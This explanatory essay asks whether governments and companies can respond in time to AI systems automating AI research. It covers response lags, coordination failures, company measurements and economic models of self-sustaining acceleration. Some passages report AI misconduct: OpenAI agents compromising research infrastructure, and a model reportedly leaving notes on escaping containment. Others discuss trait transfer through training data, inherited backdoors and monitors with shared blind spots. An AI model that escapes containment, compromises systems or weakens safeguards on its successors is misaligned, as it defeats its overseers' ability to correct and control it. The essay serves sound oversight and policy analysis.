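# Can human institutions respond in time to the risks of advanced AI?

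## What would a coordinated response to advanced AI consist of?

Policymakers now use "advanced AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which can write, program, analyse and plan across many fields. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems and increasingly use them to help build the next ones. Experts disagree about whether this practice creates a danger of its own. If it does, a response would require action by companies, parliaments, ministries and foreign governments. Economists and political scientists have long studied why such responses come late or not at all.

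A company might find, while testing a new model before release, that the model can run most of the company's research. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has reported a partial version of this. Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Leading" meant that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised.

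Before any government or rival company changed course because of such a finding, people would have to notice the danger, judge how serious it was, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Several companies and countries build these systems, so they would also have to agree on a response and keep to it.

### The technology in plain words

A model is the program produced by training, in which a company runs a very large mathematical function over text, images and other data and adjusts the function's internal numbers until its outputs improve. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a frontier AI company is one that trains such models. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training. Regulators are interested in it because it depends on chips and power lines, which, unlike ideas and code, are physical, expensive and countable.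 The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to take a series of actions towards a goal without a person prompting each one. Agents can start other agents, so a few hundred researchers can run a great many. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August 2026. By the middle of that month, the research organisation at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

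Automated AI research is any use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. It is fully automated when AI runs the whole process. This broad definition includes many uses that cause no alarm, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on a July 2025 expert workshop, records that some people regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. OpenAI describes two stages towards full automation. It says it now has an automated "research intern", which carries out clearly specified research under human direction, sometimes on tasks that would take a skilled person several days. By March 2028 it hopes to have an automated "AI researcher", which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

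In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own successors, which then do the same. Some companies use the term whenever AI helps improve models, and others only when no people are involved, as ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) points out. A law or treaty that took effect "when recursive self-improvement begins" would therefore already bind a company under the broader definition, but might not bind it for years under the narrower one.

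### Who would have to act

AI companies would act first, because they hold the test results and control the machines. Legislatures, such as the US Congress and the European Parliament, can create binding legal duties. Executive agencies apply those duties and can sometimes act under powers they already have. The main executive bodies in the United States are the Commerce Department and a White House task force under Jay Clayton.

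AI safety institutes are government bodies that test models and study their risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Both were set up to advise and evaluate, and neither began with the power to stop a release. International bodies have even less authority. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments commissioned a regular scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise on it. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes no policy recommendations, by design.

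### From a test result to an agreement

In the imagined case, only the company's staff have seen the test results at first, and whether anyone else notices depends on what the company publishes. OpenAI voluntarily releases figures on its automated research and says the law should require it and its competitors to track their progress publicly. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a disclosure rule of this kind (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

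Publishing measurements helps only if they measure the right thing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. OpenAI has the same difficulty, because it is unclear how well the numbers that are easiest to collect, such as the amount of code, reflect progress in research.

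Outsiders would then have to judge what the finding means. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to do this for the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated research, and said in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially well before it automated all of it.

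It is hard for governments to wait until this sort of dispute is settled. Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma" because officials who act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

Companies and states make decisions differently. OpenAI's managers could act on their own authority in July 2026, when the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20 they shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. They also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release.

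A government usually needs a statute to act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals before Congress in early December 2026. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain set levels of human oversight. The limits on capability growth would be a form of pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development, or of automated AI research in particular.

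OpenAI's own figures show that restricting one AI model can shift research to other models without reducing it much overall. On August 7 the company had preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined work on Astra to more secure environments. In the following week the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of it to other models, whose increased use offset about 85% of the drop, and total use in the workloads that OpenAI analysed barely changed. If the aim was to secure Astra, the restriction did not fail. But the same rule would have done almost nothing for an agency that wanted to slow AI research as a whole, and the agency might not have found out without access to the company's records.

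Suppose, though, that one government or one company does all of this well. Its rivals can carry on. Anthropic argues that a company that paused alone would change who the front-runner is and accomplish little else. The argument suits a company that wants to keep going, but Anthropic also names terms on which it expects it would slow down or pause: other developers at or near the frontier would have to do so too, verifiably. A meaningful pause, in its account, needs several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to settle beforehand what triggers the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity for pacing through international coordination, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for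 Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*

Keeping such an agreement depends on verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are doing what they promised. Anthropic thinks verification is harder for AI than for most weapons. A company can hide a training run more easily than an army can hide a missile silo, the equipment has many harmless uses, and a party that cheats while the others stop may take the lead.

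### Response lag

Response lag is the time between the appearance of a danger and the moment an institution's countermeasure takes effect. Economists who study fiscal policy, the use of taxes and public spending to steady an economy, divide this delay into three parts. Recognition lag is the time it takes to notice the problem, decision lag is the time it takes to choose and authorise a measure, and implementation lag is the time from authorisation until the measure takes effect.

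The American recession that began in December 2007 had long lags of each kind. The committee of economists that dates US recessions announced the starting point only on December 1, 2008. Congress approved tax rebates in February 2008, before that announcement, but it did not pass its main stimulus act until a year later, and federal agencies were still paying out construction money from the act in 2011. Politicians can act on incomplete evidence when the measure is familiar and voters like it.

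For AI, the recognition lag consists of noticing and judging. METR's review appeared about three months after the report it examined, and between February and August the share of research that Claude led rose from zero to about a quarter. Decision and implementation can be quick inside a company. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, for example, showed up in its computing figures within about a week.

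The draft SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. If Congress had passed the bill on December 4, 2026, the day they wrote, those measures would have begun in June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

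Fiscal policy has no counterpart to the last two steps, because a government can cut its own taxes without asking other countries. When several countries have to act together, each must recognize the problem, decide what to do and carry out its decision, and the joint response has to wait for the slowest country whose participation is necessary. Negotiation takes additional time. Anthropic cites the regime behind the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as proof that countries can build verification for complex technologies, but concedes that the infrastructure and trust behind such regimes took decades to develop.

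### Three ways to fail

Institutions may respond too slowly or fail to respond at all. The reasons for failure need to be distinguished because they require different remedies. A parliament that cannot agree may need a better voting rule, while an agency without inspectors needs to hire some.

Gridlock is a failure to decide because too many actors can block a change, even one that most people want. Political scientists call each person or body that must agree to a change a veto player. The United States has many by design. *State Capacity* (Lindsey, 2021) lists a two-house legislature, a separate executive, courts that can strike down the acts of both, and a division of power between federal, state and local government. Gridlock prevents the step of deciding, and it can also prevent the step of agreeing with other countries, since a US treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

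Belgium is the usual example of a country that could carry out decisions but not make them. After the election of June 2010, its Dutch-speaking and French-speaking parties took 541 days to form a government, largely because they could not agree on how to divide powers between the regions or what to do about an electoral district around Brussels. Civil servants kept collecting taxes and paying pensions throughout, and in the second half of 2010 they ran the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union.

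State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, through staff, expertise, information, money and enforcement. A country can pass laws without enough capacity to carry them out, as India did. In 1993 its Parliament banned employing people to clean human waste from latrines by hand, and in 2013 it passed a stronger law. But prosecutions were rare, many towns lacked the machinery to replace the workers, and people kept dying in sewers. In 2023 the Supreme Court was still ordering the authorities to end the practice.

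Rich countries also suffer from weak capacity. Lindsey's American examples include the occupation of Iraq and the botched evacuation of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Lindsey also notes that several poorer countries in East Asia contained COVID-19 much better than the United States and western Europe did. The harm from weak capacity is most obvious when a government tries to carry out a decision. With AI, weak capacity also makes it harder to notice and judge risks before that point, because an agency without technical staff has to trust a company's account of its own model.

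A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone than one they could have reached by acting together. It can break the last two steps even when every government is decisive and competent. Antarctic whaling after the Second World War is an example. The whaling nations agreed in 1946 to limit the total catch, but for years they did not divide it among themselves, so each fleet raced to kill as many whales as it could before the season closed. Companies bought faster boats, the seasons grew shorter and the blue whale nearly disappeared, which left less for all of them. The Soviet fleet also broke the limits, killing roughly 180,000 whales that it never reported, as Russian scientists disclosed in the 1990s. The whaling nations had discussed putting international observers on the ships since the 1950s, but the observers did not begin work until 1972.

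## Is AI that improves itself a distinct danger?

The argument that self-improving AI is a special danger goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

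Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", tried to make the argument more exact in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what return an AI would get from using its thinking to improve its own thinking. Progress accelerates if each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier to find, but fades if each makes the next much harder. Yudkowsky looked for evidence in the evolution of the human brain, the history of computer chips and the record of chess programs. He thought high returns likely, but conceded that nobody had a formal model to settle the question.

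The argument today has four premises: AI systems can do AI research, better systems do it better, people lose the ability to follow or correct the work as AI takes it over, and flaws in one system carry over to the systems it builds. Good and Yudkowsky wrote mainly about the growth of capability, but someone who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion can still worry about lost control and inherited flaws.

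Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" in the narrower sense, with no people involved. *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, adds two conditions. First, the improvement has to last. A model that gets a better answer by thinking longer does not qualify, because it starts from the same place next time. Second, the improved system has to take part in the next round of improvement.

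Autonomy is the share of decisions in a process that AI systems make without a human choosing or approving them. It can be low even when AI does most of the work. An AI could write all of a company's code with almost no autonomy if people chose each experiment and approved each change. At Google, AI writes more than 75% of the production code, according to 虎嗅网, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes involve little human interaction.

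### How much of the research AI already does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer does not know what the answer will look like, its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. However, a separate Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, and the kinds of work engineers hand over change from month to month. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers, and it found the obscure debugging setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days.

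Most of this evidence is about carrying out work. Anthropic sees a large remaining gap in choosing goals, and it tested a related skill, choosing the next step in an investigation. Its researchers found 129 moments in work sessions from early 2026 when a human had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

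Anthropic had deliberately picked moments where the human's choice left room for improvement. When it ran the same test on 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions beat the human's only about 20% of the time. If a single model had both success rates, 64% and 20%, researchers would have to go astray at more than two-thirds of their decision points for its suggestions to beat theirs more than half the time. A team that went astray that often would make little progress. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, because the models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that Claude is becoming useful as a second opinion when a researcher is stuck, but this falls short of running the research.

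Anthropic has since tried to measure autonomy more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that any frontier company could publish, including an index of how much research AI performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built the index. Staff drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July 2026 work records and sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working entirely alone). In August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. It led the 26% mentioned earlier and did none of the indexed tasks entirely alone.

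OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday measures labour, and a company could reach it with people still making every important decision. METR's researchers looked more directly at who decides when they spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

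*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The forecast depends on AI taking over the last tasks as quickly as it took over the earlier ones. Those tasks will probably include deciding what to work on, for which the evidence is weakest.

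### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that skill at coding will lead to skill at research. Much recent progress came from training that rewards a model when a computer can confirm that its answer is right. This method suits programming and mathematics, but a computer cannot confirm whether a research idea deserves another month of work.

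Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave models the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not the papers themselves. The models had to design a study, run it and evaluate the results, and the scientists who had written the papers graded them. The models managed the engineering but did very badly at the rest. They did not take feedback, and they kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed.

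Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Every automated loop needs a signal to replace a person's judgement about what counts as better, and a model cannot yet produce equally good signals for every layer of its own design. The agents in a swarm also have the same training, so without fresh input they tend to converge on the same ideas. Salvaggio compares the result to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

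A project Anthropic published in April 2026 offers a partial answer. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor performed alone and how well the strong model performed when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves and shared their findings with one another. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents did very well once people had given them a way to measure success, which is roughly what Salvaggio would predict.

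Anthropic also argues that AI advances mostly by making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and seldom through flashes of insight, and that Claude is already good at this work. If Anthropic is right, the "self" in self-improvement is for now a whole company, in which a few people choose directions and many AI agents do the rest. Such a company could get steadily better at building AI long before it could do without those people.

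### Does each improvement help with the next?

Newer models are clearly better at some kinds of research. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

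Direct self-modification has had more modest results. 虎嗅网 describes an agent system called ELITE that raised its score on a demanding programming benchmark from 60.0% to 85.6% by rewriting the software around the model, without changing the model itself. In another experiment, called Self-Rewriting, a mid-sized model edited its own internal numbers. It gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen and improved for eight rounds in a row. Smaller models gained nothing or damaged themselves. Nobody has yet shown a complete loop in which a model trains a generally better successor that then does the same.

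The philosopher David Thorstad gives the fullest argument against compounding in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that much of the evidence is against it. Good ideas get harder to find. The chip industry, for example, came to need about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling chip density as it did in the early 1970s. One slow step, such as a long experiment, can delay everything that depends on it. Physics limits how far hardware can improve. And in fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

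The history of chips also partly supports Thorstad's opponents. Density kept doubling for decades because the industry kept hiring, and an AI company can add researchers by running more copies of a model. Growth models can partly address whether the copies could outpace the growing difficulty of research, but experiments would still need computers. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as before and thinks AI is the main reason, but one fast year is compatible with either view. If Thorstad is right, there will be no explosion, but people might still lose control of a process that improves at an ordinary pace.

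### Could people lose the ability to correct it?

Anthropic's agents already produce far more than its staff can read. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, according to IT之家. A real-time monitor blocked about one action in 47,000. Other software examined finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, then selected roughly 50 of them for a person to review.

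Reading only a sample may be adequate, since auditors also check only some of a company's invoices. But auditors choose their samples independently of the people they audit. If a monitor has the same blind spots as the agents it watches, the 50 transcripts that reach a person will tend to leave out the ones that person most needs to read.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, do not expect people to lose control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They expect more human work to consist of instructing and supervising AI systems. In their account, supervision can work without a person watching every step. Engineers keep complex systems safe with audits, circuit breakers, limits on access and automatic shutdowns, and businesses have commercial reasons not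 to hand important decisions to unreliable machines.

All this is persuasive for a hospital or a bank, where customers, insurers and regulators punish mistakes. It is less persuasive for the research department of a frontier AI company, because the company is its own customer, can adopt a new agent the day it works, and gains a lead over its rivals by doing so. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with members of the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has automated research producing superhuman AI within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much slower change, but both groups agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

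Even good automation can erode the skills people need when it fails. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft quickly. Some of Anthropic's staff describe a similar effect. One had written no code for about five months, and another spoke of days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Anthropic chose to publish these remarks, and they don't show how common the experience is. Anthropic's engineers also correct Claude less often than they did a year earlier, which could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes, that people notice fewer of them, or both.

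People outside the companies have much less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the assessors had unusually broad access, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, predicts that the automation of AI research will happen almost entirely out of public view, with no single recognisable moment of arrival. A government could lose track of the process years before the company did.

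### Do flaws carry over?

In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a flaw can pass unnoticed from one version of a program to the next. A compiler turns readable code into machine instructions, and programmers normally use the existing compiler to build its next version. Thompson showed how to alter a compiler so that it put a back door into the program that checks passwords and copied the alteration into every new compiler it built. He could then delete the alteration from the compiler's readable code, and anyone who inspected that code would find nothing wrong.

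Language models can pass on traits through training data that appears unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write out sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the numbers contained no mention of owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different originals. A company whose models write training data for their successors could pass on more harmful traits this way. But a successor built from scratch would resemble its parent less closely than the copy did, so traits would probably pass on less easily in practice than in the experiment.

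Fist and colleagues raise a more speculative possibility. If a company put a model with a tendency towards harmful actions in charge of building its successor, the model could weaken the safeguards that its developers had planned for the new one. They mention that during a 2026 test, an OpenAI model reportedly left notes on how future models could escape the company's containment.

There are good reasons to doubt that flaws will accumulate. Programmers can detect Thompson's trick by building the suspect compiler with a second, independent compiler and comparing the results. AI companies can test each new model afresh, and much of a model's training data is human writing that no earlier model has touched. Anthropic thinks well-behaved models might solve problems that people have failed to solve in alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend. It also thinks today's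 rare misbehaviour might become more frequent and less understood with each generation of models, until people lose control.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each generation of a self-improving AI has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody detects and that persists in later generations. The chance of at least one such flaw over 20 generations is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the chance per generation is 0.5%, the total falls to about 10%.

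This calculation treats the generations as independent and assumes that the odds never change. But more capable models may be harder to test. If the 2% chance grew by a tenth with every generation, it would reach 12% by the twentieth, and the overall risk would be about 70%. If newer models were better at inspection and the chance shrank by a tenth each time, the overall risk would be about 16%.

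Shared blind spots also break the independence assumption. Suppose a company's tests are equally likely to be excellent, so that no flaw gets through, or poor, so that each generation has a 4% chance of an undetected flaw. The average chance is still 2%, but the overall risk falls slightly, from 33% to 28%, because failures cluster. If the tests are poor, the overall risk is 56%, and running them again would not reveal the problem.

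The chance of repair changes the answer most. If each generation still has a 2% chance of introducing a flaw, but people have an even chance of finding and removing an existing flaw at each later generation, the probability that the twentieth model has a flaw drops from 33% to about 4%. With only a one-in-ten chance of repair, it is about 15%. Nobody knows the true values, and a "generation" could last a year or a week. But a company can tolerate quite a few new mistakes if it keeps its ability to find old ones.

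### Earlier, or different?

Fist and colleagues, like CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, distinguish two ways automated AI research could add to risk. It could make dangers arrive sooner, and it could reduce human oversight, which would make those dangers worse or create new ones.

Biological attack is a clear example of a danger that could arrive sooner if AI improved itself. AI models can already design working viral genomes, and they beat human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. Defences against an engineered virus take a long time to develop. If several large jumps in ability came within months, attackers might have the new abilities before anyone had the defences. Fist and colleagues describe an extreme case in which jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos made in hacking come every week or every day. That would be terrible, but an engineered virus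 would be no different if people had designed the model that helped make it. A company that could somehow hire ten times as many brilliant researchers would create much the same problem.

A manufacturer can usually fix a faulty product by replacing it with a new version. This may not work with self-improving AI, because the faulty system helps to design its replacement, choose the training data and write the tests that the replacement has to pass.

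People also reproduce their mistakes, as doctors did when they taught bloodletting to their students for centuries. But medicine had rival schools, stubborn individuals and students who disagreed with their teachers, and eventually some of them started counting deaths. Thousands of copies of one model have much less of that variety. The difference is one of degree, and a company could narrow it by having another developer's models do some of the checking.

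We can separate the two pathways by varying the speed of progress and the role of people independently. If progress continues at its present pace and people still choose the experiments and approve the results, self-improvement adds little danger. Governments would still have to deal with AI-assisted hacking and other AI risks, but at about the same time as they would have without self-improvement.

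If AI progress becomes much faster but people still make the decisions, known dangers would arrive sooner. A law that took two years to pass would be written for models several generations out of date. The people in charge could also become a danger, because the models a company uses internally could move far ahead of those it sells. That would give a few executives an advantage in business, hacking or persuasion that nobody outside could match. Closer human supervision inside the company would not help, since the supervisors would be the ones with the power.

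AI that improves itself is a distinct danger because it can cause people to lose oversight of how models are built, even when progress is slow. If a company's AI agents chose the data, ran the training and graded the results for ten years, a flaw from the second year could be present in every later model, even if the models improved no faster than they do today. The employees who might have recognised the flaw would have moved on to other work. Outsiders would have time to notice odd behaviour, and comparison with a rival's model might expose the flaw, so it need not end in disaster. But it would still be hard to correct, and that difficulty would come entirely from self-improvement.

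When progress is fast and people no longer make the decisions, both problems occur together. Twenty generations of AI systems might pass in a year or two, and a flaw could spread through most of them before anyone had finished investigating the earliest. This case is closest to the one Good described, and his condition that the machine be docile matters most here.

Fast progress may be hard to sustain while people stay firmly in charge. As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, the company has found that human review is a new bottleneck. A company in that position can hire reviewers, accept a slower pace or let AI do more of the checking. Checking less could save a lot. In the study *RSI Tax*, as described by 虎嗅网, verification made up between 75% and 94% of the cost of self-improvement. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they enter its codebase. The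 company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that led to earlier incidents on its website. Delegating review to Claude can therefore improve the code, but it leaves fewer checks that do not depend on Claude.

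## How fast could self-improvement go, and how much time would institutions have?

Nobody had a formal model of the returns to self-improvement when Yudkowsky wrote about them in 2013, but economists have since built several. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when AI would produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. The paper treats this as a separate question from automation. A company could automate all of its research and still make slower progress if each new idea were much harder to find than the last.

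### Two feedback loops

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing a developer needs to train an AI model to a given standard. If a new method reaches the same standard with half the computing, efficiency has doubled. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. An AI model's capability depends on both algorithmic efficiency and the amount of computing used to train it.

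An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3.

In one feedback loop, past discoveries directly affect new ones. They can give researchers better tools, but they also use up the easy ideas. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to past ones is well below one, as the chip industry's growing need for researchers suggests.

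The other loop runs through AI. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities of these two steps. If 1% more efficiency yields 0.8% more capability, and 1% more capability yields 0.5% more discovery, the loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Acceleration sustains itself when the strengths of the two loops add up to more than one, because the growth rate is the ratio of new discoveries to the existing stock. If the stock rises by 10%, percentage growth speeds up when discoveries rise by 11% and slows down when they rise by only 9%.

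Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the direct loop has a strength of 0.5 and the AI loop 0.4, for a total of 0.9. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate falls by about 7%. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the tenth takes about 22, and growth keeps slowing toward zero. If the AI loop has a strength of 0.6 instead, the total is 1.1, the growth rate rises by about 7% with each doubling, and the tenth doubling takes about six and a half months. Ten doublings, a gain of roughly a thousandfold, take almost 14 years in the slowing case and seven and a half in the accelerating one.

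If the total stayed at 1.1 forever, each doubling would be shorter than the last, and infinitely many would fit into about 15 years. This is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense some economists use. Nothing real grows without limit, so the elasticities would have to fall at some point. Early on, though, the two cases look much alike. The second doubling takes about 11 months in this case and 13 in the other, a difference that noisy benchmarks could easily hide.

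### Is the total above one?

To test the condition against data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. They also assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency grow at the same rate, since efficiency, research staff and experimental computing have each roughly tripled every year. Under that assumption, the condition holds only if a 0.065-point gain increases research by at least 1%, or about 15% for a full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

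One rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9% for each point added to Claude's score. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, the productivity gain was not clearly above zero. Claude's score rose by 16 points between then and the release of Opus 4.8, and a gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, comes to about fourfold.

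The engineers were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, which would make the true figure lower than 9%. But 9% is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing, so the latest point may have had a considerably larger effect than the first. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by September 2026, though they do not rule it out in the near future.

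Modest changes to the inputs could reverse the conclusion. One cited estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Other evidence points to a higher threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than before and results are not keeping pace, each unit of effort achieves less, and AI has to contribute more to compensate.

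### Bottlenecks

Even if the total rose above one, it might not stay there. A loop weakens when something it needs runs short, most obviously human labour. If AI agents can write and test code but lack the taste to choose good experiments, doubling the number of agents mostly produces more proposals for a few busy people to review.

Computing for experiments is another possible bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. A thousand extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips. They might design smaller and better experiments, but nobody knows how far better design can substitute for computing. Two economists tried to estimate this from changes in wages and chip prices, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams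 randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare the results, though they admit this would be expensive.

Training compute could also hold progress back, because some of the best algorithmic ideas help only in very large models. Data may be an even bigger constraint. Much of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better training data, and a company can filter the bad text out of a dataset only once. But AI systems can help build the practice tasks that companies now use in training, so the data constraint may ease as models improve.

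If AI can improve only some parts of the self-improvement loop, growth could speed up and then die down. Suppose AI can improve a process that accounts for half the cost of training, but not the process that accounts for the other half. Even if AI made the first process free, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the second.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The loop in which AI improves AI only requires models that are good at improving algorithms. As Salvaggio's argument about coding and research would suggest, models could improve quickly at work a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but slowly at medicine or management.

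### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition using a quantity like the reproduction number of a disease. An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other on average. In Burtsev's model, a small improvement in AI research grows from one generation of AI models to the next when the equivalent quantity is above one, and fades when it is below one.

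Burtsev calculates the number by multiplying the boost that better AI could give to research by the share of that boost that survives testing, review and deployment, then dividing by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the potential boost is 2, the surviving share is 40% and the difficulty is 1, the number is 0.8. If the company streamlines its review until 60% of the boost survives, the number rises to 1.2, even though the model is no more capable. So the human review that Anthropic describes as a bottleneck may also be keeping its research below the threshold.

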